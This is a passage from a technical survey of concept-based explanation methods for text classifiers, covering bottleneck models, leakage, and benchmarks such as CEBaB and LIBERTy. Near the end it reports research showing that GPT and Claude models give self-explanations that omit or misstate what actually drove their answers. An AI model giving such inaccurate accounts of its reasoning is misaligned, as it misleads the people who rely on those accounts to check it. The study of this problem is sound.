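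Yeh and colleagues also tried the method on a film-review classifier, where four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. One covered blunt criticism ("awful", "waste") and another covered milder negative wording ("not", "even", "too"). Adding five fragments of blunt criticism to the end of each review lowered the average positive score from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding milder fragments lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP value, 0.306 against 0.280. The researchers suggest that it helps with weakly negative reviews that the blunt concept doesn't explain well. If so, the ConceptSHAP value reflects how useful a concept is for reconstructing predictions, which can differ from how much it changes them.

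### Training concepts to have an effect

Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* that removing concepts chosen for recovering a model's predictions often has little effect on those predictions. In a film review example from AI Singapore's *HI-Concept*, a summary of the later version of this work, a method may explain a negative label by a "weather" concept because "hot" often appears in the phrase "hot mess". Removing that concept doesn't change the label.

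Their method, HI-Concept, builds on the ConceptSHAP design and adds a term that rewards concepts for changing the output when removed:

L_cause = −Σ | F(R(p without concept i)) − F(R(p)) |

where p lists the strengths of the concepts in a text, and the sum runs over texts and removed concepts. With BERT as a news classifier, the concepts recovered 99.92% of its predictions when the researchers left out this term, and removing one concept changed the recovery rate by 2.95 points on average. With the term included, the concepts recovered 99.90%, and removing one changed the rate by 10.54 points. Two sets of concepts can therefore recover predictions equally well and differ greatly in their effects.

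Training may partly create the effects it is supposed to find. R and the concepts are trained together, so training can increase the measured effect by making R's output degrade whenever a concept is missing. Another loss term keeps R's output close to real activations, but the method computes it with every concept in place, so it doesn't constrain the output after a removal. AI Singapore nonetheless presents this term as a guarantee that the altered activations are still meaningful.

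Zhao and colleagues also asked four people to pick the words that caused each label. HI-Concept gave those words an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. This is evidence only that HI-Concept's explanations are plausible. The researchers advise treating HI-Concept as an assistive tool, not as ground truth.

### Sparse autoencoders and ClassifSAE

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. It has two steps:

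z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z gives the strength of each feature, and each column of W_dec gives one feature's direction. In the version used here, σ keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training mainly minimizes the reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², relative to how much the activations vary. The features omit whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, even if the classifier relies on it.

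*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) adapts SAEs to explain classifiers. Its method, ClassifSAE, trains the SAE together with a small linear classifier that has to reproduce the language model's label from a subset of the features. This pushes the features that matter for the label into the subset, and only features in the subset count as concepts. A penalty discourages any feature from being active in more than 10% of texts. The loss gives reproducing the label 100 times the weight of reconstruction.

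The experiments used seven language models: BERT, DeBERTa-v3, two sizes of Pythia, GPT-J, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The four datasets covered news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. Each method had to find 20 concepts. The table gives the range across the seven models of results averaged over the datasets.

| Method | Labels unchanged after reconstruction | Labels flipped by removing an active concept | Coherence of a concept's texts | Share of texts in which a concept is active |
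|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 93.6–99.8% | 2.4–3.7% | 0.01–0.06 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 89.2–98.0% | 0.5–6.6% | 0.19–0.39 | 23–38% |
| HI-Concept | 98.3–99.7% | 7.3–33.8% | 0.06–0.20 | 39–62% |
| Plain SAE | 88.9–98.5% | 2.0–16.0% | 0.06–0.31 | 18–45% |
| ClassifSAE | 95.9–98.4% | 9.9–17.6% | 0.35–0.47 | 8–10% |

ICA is an older statistical method that splits a signal into independent parts. Coherence is a standardized measure of the similarity among texts that activate the same concept, computed with a separate sentence encoder.

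HI-Concept flipped the most labels on six of the seven models, as expected from its training. The exception was Llama, where it flipped 7.3% and ClassifSAE flipped 17.6%. ClassifSAE flipped more labels than the plain SAE on every model except Mistral, where the plain SAE flipped 11.6% and ClassifSAE 11.3%. ClassifSAE's concepts were the most coherent on six of the seven models, with ConceptSHAP slightly ahead on Llama. On the news data, its concepts included finer topics such as technology companies and cybersecurity. ClassifSAE was also much faster to train. For Llama on the news data, it took 14 minutes, compared with 46 for ConceptSHAP and 84 for HI-Concept.

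The flip rates cover only texts in which the removed concept was active. Le Bail and colleagues chose this measure so that rare but important concepts would not look weak. Over the whole dataset, the gap between the methods is much wider. On GPT-J, multiplying the average flip rate by the average activity suggests that removing one HI-Concept concept changes the label of about 15% of all texts, compared with about 1% for one ClassifSAE concept.

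All these effects are measured relative to the reconstructed activations, ĥ, so they describe the original classifier only to the extent that the reconstruction preserves its behavior. With the plain SAE on Llama, reconstruction alone changed 11% of the labels. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods don't yet combine strong effects with easily understood concepts.

### Lenient tests

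In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja argue that the usual tests exaggerate how faithful these explanations are. They studied image models, but the methods they tested included ConceptSHAP and SAEs.

They first object to surrogates that do calculations a person couldn't do from a list of concepts alone. To score an explanation, ConceptSHAP's test trains a network to turn concept strengths back into activations, then runs the rest of the original model on them. The test also doesn't use the importance scores that the person sees, and it checks only the top label.

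Their alternative, SURF, uses a plain weighted sum:

ŷ_k = Σⱼ αₖⱼ pₖⱼ

where pₖⱼ is the strength of concept j for label k, and αₖⱼ is its stated importance. SURF compares the results with the model's scores for all labels. One of its two error measures is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

To compare the tests, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They used the weights of the model's own final layer as the perfect explanation, then replaced parts of it with random numbers. ICE, in the table, is another explanation method for images, and its test has no trainable parts. The first three numeric columns show how often the surrogate chose the same top label as the model.

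| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's test | ICE's test | SURF | SURF's probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Right concepts, random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importances | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's test gave the random explanation a far better score than the perfect one. Its surrogate has about a million trainable parameters, enough to recover the right label from random directions. ICE's test did not detect that the importances were random. In the middle row, SURF's surrogate agreed with the model on the top label 97.5% of the time even though its probabilities were badly wrong, so a test of top-label agreement can miss large errors.

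They then used SURF to score seven explanation methods on an object classifier, with five concepts per label. An SAE did best, with a probability error of 0.195. ICE matched the model's top label for 98.9% of images but had an error of 0.628. ConceptSHAP's error was 0.882, about the same as a random explanation's.

Kumar and Ahuja also reject tests that delete concepts, which would include the one behind the flip rates that Le Bail and colleagues report. Setting a concept to zero may not fully remove it, may disturb other concepts, and may produce activations unlike any the model normally encounters. They cite work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on such unusual inputs and so hid its reliance on undesirable features.

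Without deletion, however, SURF can credit a concept that has no effect on the model's output. It checks whether an explanation reproduces that output on ordinary inputs, and a concept can do so merely by being correlated with one the model uses. If headache and light sensitivity always appeared together in the invented posts, an explanation that named only headache would get a perfect score even if the model used only light sensitivity. Exposing the mistake would require changing one symptom without the other.

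It is also unclear how far the findings carry over to text. Checking only whether the top labels agree misses less when there are only two labels, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other. SURF also applies only to a model's final layer, where the model's calculation is a weighted sum. Le Bail and colleagues took their concepts from an earlier point in five of their seven models, so SURF in its current form can't score those concepts.

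## Does it help to build the classifier so that it must decide through named concepts?

The methods so far explain a classifier that someone trained without any concepts in mind. A concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in. It gives a text a score for each concept on a fixed list, then computes the label from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the two steps as

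ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here g is the encoder, a large network that turns the input x into a list of concept scores ĉ, and f is the final layer, usually a weighted sum. For a diagnosis classifier with two concepts, the final layer might be

P(migraine) = σ(b + w₁ĉ₁ + w₂ĉ₂)

where ĉ₁ is the headache score, ĉ₂ is the light-sensitivity score, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If w₁ is zero, the headache score can't affect the label, and anyone can see this from the weights. The explanation of this last step is exact, with no need for a surrogate.

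### Training the model and correcting its concepts

Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts c and the outcome y. In joint training, the encoder and the final layer learn together, with the loss

L = L_label(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

A larger λ puts more weight on getting the concepts right. In sequential training, the encoder learns the concepts first, and the final layer then learns from the encoder's scores. In independent training, the final layer learns from the true concept values and receives the encoder's scores only when the model is in use.

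Koh and colleagues compared the three on grading arthritis in knee X-rays, with 10 concepts such as bone spurs, and on naming bird species in photographs, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Training | Error in arthritis grade (scale 0–3) | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

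The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the X-rays, where radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points.

A user who disagrees with a concept score can replace it, and the final layer then computes a new prediction. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten X-ray scores with a radiologist's values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results when they replaced all ten, probably because it trains the final layer on true concept values. Corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model with a very small λ, because its scores matched the concepts less closely.

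Such a correction changes the model's estimate of a concept, not the concept itself in the patient or the text. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the swelling score can still improve the predicted grade. The weights also don't give the causal concept effect directly. Deleting the headache from a post might lower the encoder's light-sensitivity score too, and the effect on the label would include both changes.

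### Bottlenecks for text

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, added a concept layer to language models such as BERT. For film reviews, they started with a few human-labelled concepts, such as acting and storyline. They then asked ChatGPT to suggest more, such as the soundtrack, and to mark each concept in each review as positive, negative or unknown. Standard models usually predicted the final label most accurately. Among the models with a concept layer, those trained jointly did best.

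*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Text Bottleneck Models, in which a language model chooses the concepts and measures them in every text. A linear layer then predicts the label from those measurements. According to *ClinStructor* (2025), each round trains the bottleneck model, finds the texts with the largest errors, and has the language model propose new concepts from them. Calling the language model repeatedly is expensive, and the evaluation used only about 250 examples per dataset.

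In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) avoid most of these calls. ChatGPT lists concepts for each label, and a sentence encoder scores each text by its similarity to each concept. A language model with a concept layer learns to reproduce these scores, and a linear layer with few non-zero weights predicts the label. For comparison, they also built a bottleneck like those in the two earlier methods, using Llama 3 8B to label the concepts in 1,000 texts per dataset. The table gives accuracy on the final label.

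| Classifier | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, no concepts | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| Sun and colleagues, corrected scores | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Sun and colleagues, uncorrected scores | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| LLM-labelled bottleneck | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |

Sun and colleagues' uncorrected version did worse than the LLM-labelled one on three of the four datasets, although they write that even this version significantly outperforms it. The corrected version does match the unconstrained classifier.

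However, the correction uses each training text's true label. It sets a concept's training score to zero whenever ChatGPT listed that concept under a different label. Suppose ChatGPT listed headache under "migraine". A training post about sinusitis that mentions a terrible headache would then get a headache score of zero. The encoder would learn something closer to "headache, in a post that looks like migraine", but this would still appear in the final layer as simply "headache". Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from concept scores that no longer mean what their names suggest.

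Sun and colleagues also report that people rated their model's explanations 1.5 times as highly as those of earlier models. The raters judged whether texts fitted a concept and which of two explanations was better. Sun and colleagues call this a test of faithfulness, but in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms it is mostly a test of plausibility.

### How a concept score leaks

A concept score can carry information about the label that has nothing to do with the concept. Researchers call this leakage.

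To see how it works, take the 200 invented posts again, and suppose that "migraine" is the correct label exactly when a post mentions light sensitivity. The list of concepts includes only headache. The encoder gives a headache score of 0.83 to posts that mention both symptoms and 0.81 to posts that mention only a headache. Both scores should mean "headache present", with almost the same confidence. But the final layer can learn

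P(migraine) = σ(500 × (ĉ₁ − 0.82))

which is 0.993 for a score of 0.83 and 0.007 for a score of 0.81.

| Symptoms in the post | Posts | Headache score | Label | Label with the true value (1 or 0) as the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | 0.83 | migraine | migraine |
| Headache only | 30 | 0.81 | other | migraine |
| Light sensitivity only | 10 | 0.19 | other | other |
| Neither | 70 | 0.17 | other | other |

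The model classifies 190 of the 200 posts correctly, or 95%. A classifier that used only whether a headache was present could get at most 80% right. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as this difference, which is 15 percentage points here.

A check of concept accuracy would not reveal the problem, because every headache score rounds to the right answer. The explanation would attribute every "migraine" label to headache and omit light sensitivity. If a doctor entered the true headache values by hand, accuracy would fall to 80%, because the scores for the 30 posts with only a headache would rise from 0.81 to 1 and the model would label those posts "migraine".

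Joint training directly encourages leakage, because the encoder can lower its loss by adding information to the concept scores that helps predict the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also happens in sequential training. They used images of handwritten digits, half of them odd and half even, and removed every 4 and 5. They trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", then trained a second network to tell odd from even using only the two scores. Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values could give no more than 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%.

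Mahinpei and colleagues explain this by arguing that a score depends on how far an input lies from the encoder's boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 may lie closer to that boundary than a 0, so the score preserves part of the layout of the data, which the next network can use.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found more leakage with incomplete lists of concepts in 14 of 15 classes of model. It also found more in 7 of 9 classes when the final layer was too simple for the task, such as a weighted sum when the label depends on combinations of concepts. A simple final layer makes a bottleneck readable, but it can therefore also cause the concept scores to carry information that people can't read from them.

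Independent training is one remedy. Its final layer learns only from true concept values, so it cannot learn a threshold like 0.82. But accuracy can fall sharply. When Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, reduced the bird concepts to 22, an independent bottleneck named 47.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 73.3% for a model that allows leakage. With all 112 concepts, Koh and colleagues found a gap of only about 4 points between independent and joint training, so the loss seems to depend mainly on how much the concept list leaves out. Rounding every score to yes or no is another option, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together encode a good deal about the input.

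Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept lists are normal and that some leakage is therefore worth having. The leaky model in this comparison has 500 unlabelled activations in addition to its 22 concept scores, and its training rewards correct predictions when a user supplies the true concepts. It responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched the independent model's top five.

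This is good evidence that the model uses the listed concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain its predictions. Something outside the 22 true concept values must account for the extra 26 points of accuracy, and hundreds of small weights can have a large combined effect even if none of them is in the top five.

### Arranging the concepts along a causal graph

An ordinary bottleneck connects every concept directly to the label. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* that this can mislead. If a model explains a lung cancer diagnosis by both smoking and a cough, a reader might conclude that treating the cough would reduce the risk of cancer. Their models instead pass information through the concepts along a graph of how the data are generated, so smoking can affect one variable, which affects the next.

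To obtain the graph, a causal discovery algorithm first infers connections from statistical patterns in the concept labels, leaving some without a direction. A language model with access to relevant documents then chooses a direction for each of these or deletes it. Experts could also supply the whole graph. The model computes each concept or label Vᵢ from its direct causes:

Vᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼVⱼ

A separate network sets the weights θᵢⱼ anew for each input.

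The graph describes the world as accurately as the discovery procedure can recover it. On synthetic data with known graphs, the recovered graph had 1 wrong connection when the true graph had 8 connections, and 22 wrong connections when it had 66. The graph also describes part of the classifier, because the classifier has to follow it when computing a decision. By construction, fixing a variable blocks any influence its causes have through it. In an invented hiring task with photographs of faces, attractiveness affected the decision only through a variable called "qualified". Once De Felice and colleagues fixed that variable, changing the attractiveness concept had no effect on the decision. In an ordinary linear bottleneck, the same change still had an effect of 21.9 percentage points.

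The guarantee covers only the concept values. The weights come from the photograph, so an attractive face could still influence the decision through them. Information reached the decision through the weights when De Felice and colleagues removed some concepts from a synthetic medical dataset. Their model's accuracy was 70.8%, close to the 71.0% of an unconstrained network, while a linear bottleneck reached 56.0%. They attribute the difference to leftover information from the input.

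The design also suits some tasks better than others. In the patients' posts, the illness causes the symptoms, so a model that followed the causal arrows would predict migraine directly from the encoder and then predict headache from migraine. Correcting the headache score would not change the diagnosis. The paper's experiments used only images and synthetic tables, not text.

### Distilling an existing classifier

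A bottleneck explains only the model that contains it. A hospital that already uses another classifier learns nothing about that classifier by training a bottleneck on the same posts, even if the two agree on most patients. Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, keep the existing classifier and train a surrogate to imitate its score through a graph of concepts. One network reads the input and gives each concept a starting value uₖ. The surrogate then works through the graph in causal order:

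ĉₖ = σ(bₖ + σ⁻¹(uₖ) + Σⱼ wⱼₖσ⁻¹(ĉⱼ))

The sum runs over the concepts with an arrow into concept k. A similar formula without the uₖ term gives the classifier's score. To estimate a concept's effect, the method intervenes on that concept in the surrogate and recomputes the score.

Experts or a causal discovery algorithm must provide the graph beforehand. Moreira and colleagues tried three discovery algorithms on the concept labels and the classifier's scores, and allowed no arrows out of the score. In the resulting graph, only the arrows into the score are claims about the classifier, while the rest describe the data.

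The method leaves the original classifier unchanged, so its accuracy stays the same. For online payments, with false alarms limited to 5%, the original network caught 63.4% of fraud, while a jointly trained bottleneck caught 47.5%. The surrogate's output also follows the graph exactly. Whether the original classifier does too depends on two assumptions that Moreira and colleagues state: the concepts must be complete enough to determine the classifier's score, and no unmeasured variable may be a common cause of two concepts.

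Moreira and colleagues measured how closely the surrogate's scores matched the classifier's, with 100% meaning identical. On the fraud data, the version with fixed weights reached 96.6%, and a version that adjusts its weights to each case reached 99.3%. They acknowledge that the second version does better because it receives the classifier's score as an input. It can therefore choose weights that reproduce the score almost regardless of the concepts, so its closer match is little evidence that the graph is right. Neither figure shows what the original classifier would do if a concept in a real transaction changed.

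### The unexplained encoder

Even a bottleneck with no leakage explains only how the concept scores lead to the label. Most of the computation happens in the encoder, which produces those scores and is as opaque as any other network. In a Text Bottleneck Model, the encoder is a large language model, so how it assigns a value to each concept remains unexplained.

An encoder can also pick up spurious cues. De Felice and colleagues trained models to tell odd digits from even ones on images in which every odd digit was green, then tested them on images with the colours reversed. All the models failed, including the one whose graph had no arrow from colour to the label, because the encoders had learned to rely on colour. Entering the true digit by hand raised that model's accuracy to about 90%. Bottlenecks may still reduce such errors. When Koh and colleagues placed each bird species against a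 characteristic background, then shuffled the backgrounds, a joint bottleneck misclassified 48% of the birds, compared with 63% for a standard network.

In a hiring classifier, the final layer might show that "communication skills" decided an application and that gender had a weight of zero. But gender still affects the decision if the encoder gives the same letter a higher communication score when a man's name is at the top. Changing the name can detect this if the test measures the effect on the communication score instead of the label.

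## How close do explanations come when the effect of a concept is known?

To check an explanation method, researchers need texts for which they have already measured a concept's effect on the classifier. Measuring the effect requires pairs of texts that differ in one concept, which ordinary datasets don't contain. The benchmark CEBaB supplies pairs written by people, and LIBERTy supplies pairs that a language model generated from an explicit causal model.

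### Restaurant reviews edited by people

To build CEBaB (2022), Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable so that each described the food, service, ambiance or noise positively, negatively or not at all. This produced 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled the concepts in each text and five gave it a star rating. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

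The researchers fine-tuned BERT to predict the star rating and compared its predictions for the two texts in each pair.

| Concept changed from negative to positive | Change in people's ratings (stars) | Change in BERT's prediction (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT reacted more strongly to service and ambiance than people did. An explanation of BERT should reproduce the right-hand column, even where it differs from how diners judge restaurants.

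Abraham and colleagues tested six explanation methods against a simple baseline, matching on predicted concept values. None beat it, and only two equalled it on any measure: INLP, the repeated probing and removal that Elazar and colleagues also used, and S-Learner, a regression on the predicted concept values. The other four, TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and the difference of averages, did worse.

Abraham and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven. The matching baseline had access to the concept's new value and to predictions for the other concepts, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM had neither. CausaLM and INLP can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, but many of the pairs change a bad meal into a good one. Part of the baseline's lead may therefore come from the extra information.

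### Texts generated from a causal model

The reviews in CEBaB are short, and the edits are people's guesses about what a diner would have written after a different experience. In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues instead calculate what would have changed, using a structural causal model they wrote for each of three datasets: interviews with nurses (used to predict workplace violence), patients' forum posts, and job applicants' personal statements. GPT-4o turns the concept values from these models into text.

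One equation in the nursing data sets the nurse's department:

D = round(0.5G + 0.4R + 0.4 + ε), limited to the range 0 to 3

G is gender (0 for female, 1 for male), R is a number from 0 to 3 that stands for race, and ε is random noise. The values of D stand for family practice, intensive care, psychiatric care and emergency care. For example, a female nurse with R = 1 and ε = 0.3 has a sum of 1.1, so she works in intensive care. To create the counterfactual for gender, the program keeps R and ε the same and sets G to 1. The sum becomes 1.6, which puts the nurse in psychiatric care. The program recalculates everything else that depends on gender in the same way, and GPT-4o writes the interview again.

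Race is not a quantity, and the equation isn't meant to describe real hospitals. Toker and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the benchmark tests claims about the classifier. The classifier responds to these texts in some definite way, whether or not they reflect the world.

Generating a text twice could also change details that have nothing to do with gender. To limit this, the researchers turn off GPT-4o's random word selection and give it the same template and persona both times. The template sets the text's structure, and the persona supplies a few facts about its author, such as a hobby. The three datasets contain 3,247 pairs in total.

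Toker and colleagues used these pairs to measure concept effects in five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model for each task, and prompted Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without training them on the data.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

Each effect is a list of changes in probability, one per label. The table gives invented measurements and estimates for two changes to a patient's post.

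| | Migraine | Sinusitis | Influenza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing light sensitivity, measured | −0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Removing light sensitivity, estimated | −0.20 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Adding facial pain, measured | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Adding facial pain, estimated | −0.05 | +0.25 | −0.20 |

Error distance is the average of three measures of how far the estimate e is from the measured effect m:

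ED = ⅓ [ (1 − cos(m, e)) + ‖m − e‖ + | ‖m‖ − ‖e‖ | ]

The first term compares only the directions of the two lists, the second reflects both direction and size, and the third compares only size. The estimate for light sensitivity has the right direction but half the right size. Its three terms are 0, 0.255 and 0.255, so its error distance is 0.17, compared with 0 for a perfect estimate.

Order-faithfulness turns the requirement that Gat and colleagues proposed into a score. For two concept changes, it is the share of labels k for which

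sign(m₁ₖ − m₂ₖ) = sign(e₁ₖ − e₂ₖ)

In the example, the estimates put the two changes in the right order for migraine and influenza. For sinusitis, they wrongly give facial pain the larger effect. The score is therefore 2/3. Random estimates would score about 0.5 if there were no ties.

Error distance penalizes estimates that are consistently half the right size, but order-faithfulness does not. Order-faithfulness can therefore score methods whose importance values aren't in units of probability.

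### Results on LIBERTy

Each cell in the table gives the error distance followed by the order-faithfulness for single texts.

| Method | All data and models | Disease data | DeBERTa | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 / 0.74 | 0.36 / 0.75 | 0.16 / 0.88 | 0.48 / 0.70 |
| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.44 / 0.69 | 0.44 / 0.70 | 0.34 / 0.78 | 0.52 / 0.68 |
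| Matching on exact concept values | 0.45 / 0.69 | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.38 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.67 |
| Matching with a sentence encoder | 0.49 / 0.65 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.53 / 0.67 |
| Matching with an untuned DeBERTa | 0.51 / 0.64 | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.49 |
| LEACE | — | 0.65 / 0.46 | 0.62 / 0.42 | — |

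Matching with a fine-tuned encoder did best throughout, but its result on DeBERTa probably overstates how well it works. The encoder is itself a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to predict the same labels, so it is nearly a copy of the model being explained. On GPT-4o, this method was only slightly ahead of the other matching methods.

Toker and colleagues ran LEACE only on the disease data, where erasing a concept has a clear meaning, and only on the three fine-tuned models. LEACE's scores of 0.65 and 0.46 therefore aren't comparable with the overall averages. Generated counterfactuals did slightly worse than LEACE on the disease data, although the counterfactual figures also cover Llama and GPT-4o. Neither method ordered effects better than chance.

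The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, gives only global explanations. When Toker and colleagues scored the methods on how well they ranked concepts across a whole dataset, fine-tuned matching got 0.85, generated counterfactuals 0.61 and ConceptSHAP 0.41.

An explanation method can be accurate on average and still make an important mistake. When GPT-4o screened job applications, work experience, education and race had the largest measured effects. The top three were education, work experience and age according to fine-tuned matching, and education, work experience and socioeconomic status according to generated counterfactuals. Both lists left out race, so an employer who relied on either one to check for discrimination would have missed its effect.

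The pairs also show how strongly each model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that Llama and GPT-4o respond less to demographic concepts than the fine-tuned models do, and suspect safety training is the reason. But in the nursing data, race affected GPT-4o more than any other model, with a score of 0.72 compared to 0.35 for DeBERTa. The two prompted models were also never trained on these datasets, so they could not have learned the invented links between demographics and outcomes. That could explain much of the difference even if safety training had no effect.

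### Why rewriting did well on one benchmark and badly on the other

On CEBaB, counterfactuals written by language models gave better explanations than matching did, as Gat and colleagues found. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each benchmark obtains its reference texts. A crowdworker asked to make a review describe the service as friendly changes only a few words, and a language model does much the same. Similar edits lead to similar changes in the classifier's output, especially in short reviews. Toker and colleagues conclude that CEBaB mostly tests how well a method imitates human editing.

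In LIBERTy, changing a nurse's gender can also change the nurse's department. A rewriter cannot infer this change because it is given neither the equation that determines the department nor the noise. Matching at least uses other texts generated by the same process, in which men and women already work in different departments.

This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark also favours matching in another way. GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the texts available for matching, while Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the generated counterfactuals. If a classifier is sensitive to the difference in style between the two models, Gemini's edits will look less accurate even when they change the right concepts. An experiment in which GPT-4o generated the counterfactuals would help separate the two causes.

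Matching might also do less well on real texts. People gave LIBERTy's texts average scores above 4.7 out of 5 for fluency and coherence, and 4.44 for the plausibility of the counterfactuals. These ratings don't show that GPT-4o mentions symptoms the way patients do. Real posts may leave symptoms out, describe them vaguely or contradict themselves, which would make good matches harder to find. GPT-4o is also one of the models under study, so it classifies texts that it wrote.

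### The model's own reasons

One can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. Matton and colleagues test such self-explanations by comparing two numbers for each concept in a question. The causal effect (CE) is how much the model's answers change when the concept changes. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason. Their score, causal concept faithfulness, is the correlation between the two across the concepts in question x:

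F(x) = corr( CE(x), EE(x) )

A score of 1 means the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects. A negative score means they tend to mention the less influential ones. Most questions contain only a few concepts, so a statistical model pools information across questions and pulls each score towards the average. GPT-4o writes the edited questions and judges which concepts each explanation presents as reasons.

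The experiments used 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 answers to each version of a question. The table gives the average scores with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

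The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models is uncertain, but the individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which man is generally incompetent. Each cell gives the causal effect followed by the explanation-implied effect.

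| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Score for the question | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

All three models almost always answered "undetermined", and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The question was just as ambiguous, so ambiguity alone can't explain the original answers. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training made the models avoid choosing when a question mentions social groups, and that the explanations hide this.

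Swapping the men's wealth also revealed a bias. When the man who asked for help was rich, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose him, but its explanations almost never mentioned wealth. Its score is still high, at 0.72, because its explanations did mention the concept with the largest effect.

Claude's score of 0.45 is even less informative. All three concepts had the same tiny effect to two decimal places, so there was hardly any influence to report. The score probably comes mostly from the pooling.

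The explanations for the medical questions had similar omissions. In a case about a young woman with signs of an eating disorder, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32). None of Claude's explanations mentioned it, though all of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

### Can an explanation help someone predict the model?

A more favourable result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They start from the idea that a good explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The observer, another language model, sees one case and the model's answer, then predicts the answer to a second case that differs in at most two features. It does this with and without the explanation. The score is the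 share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

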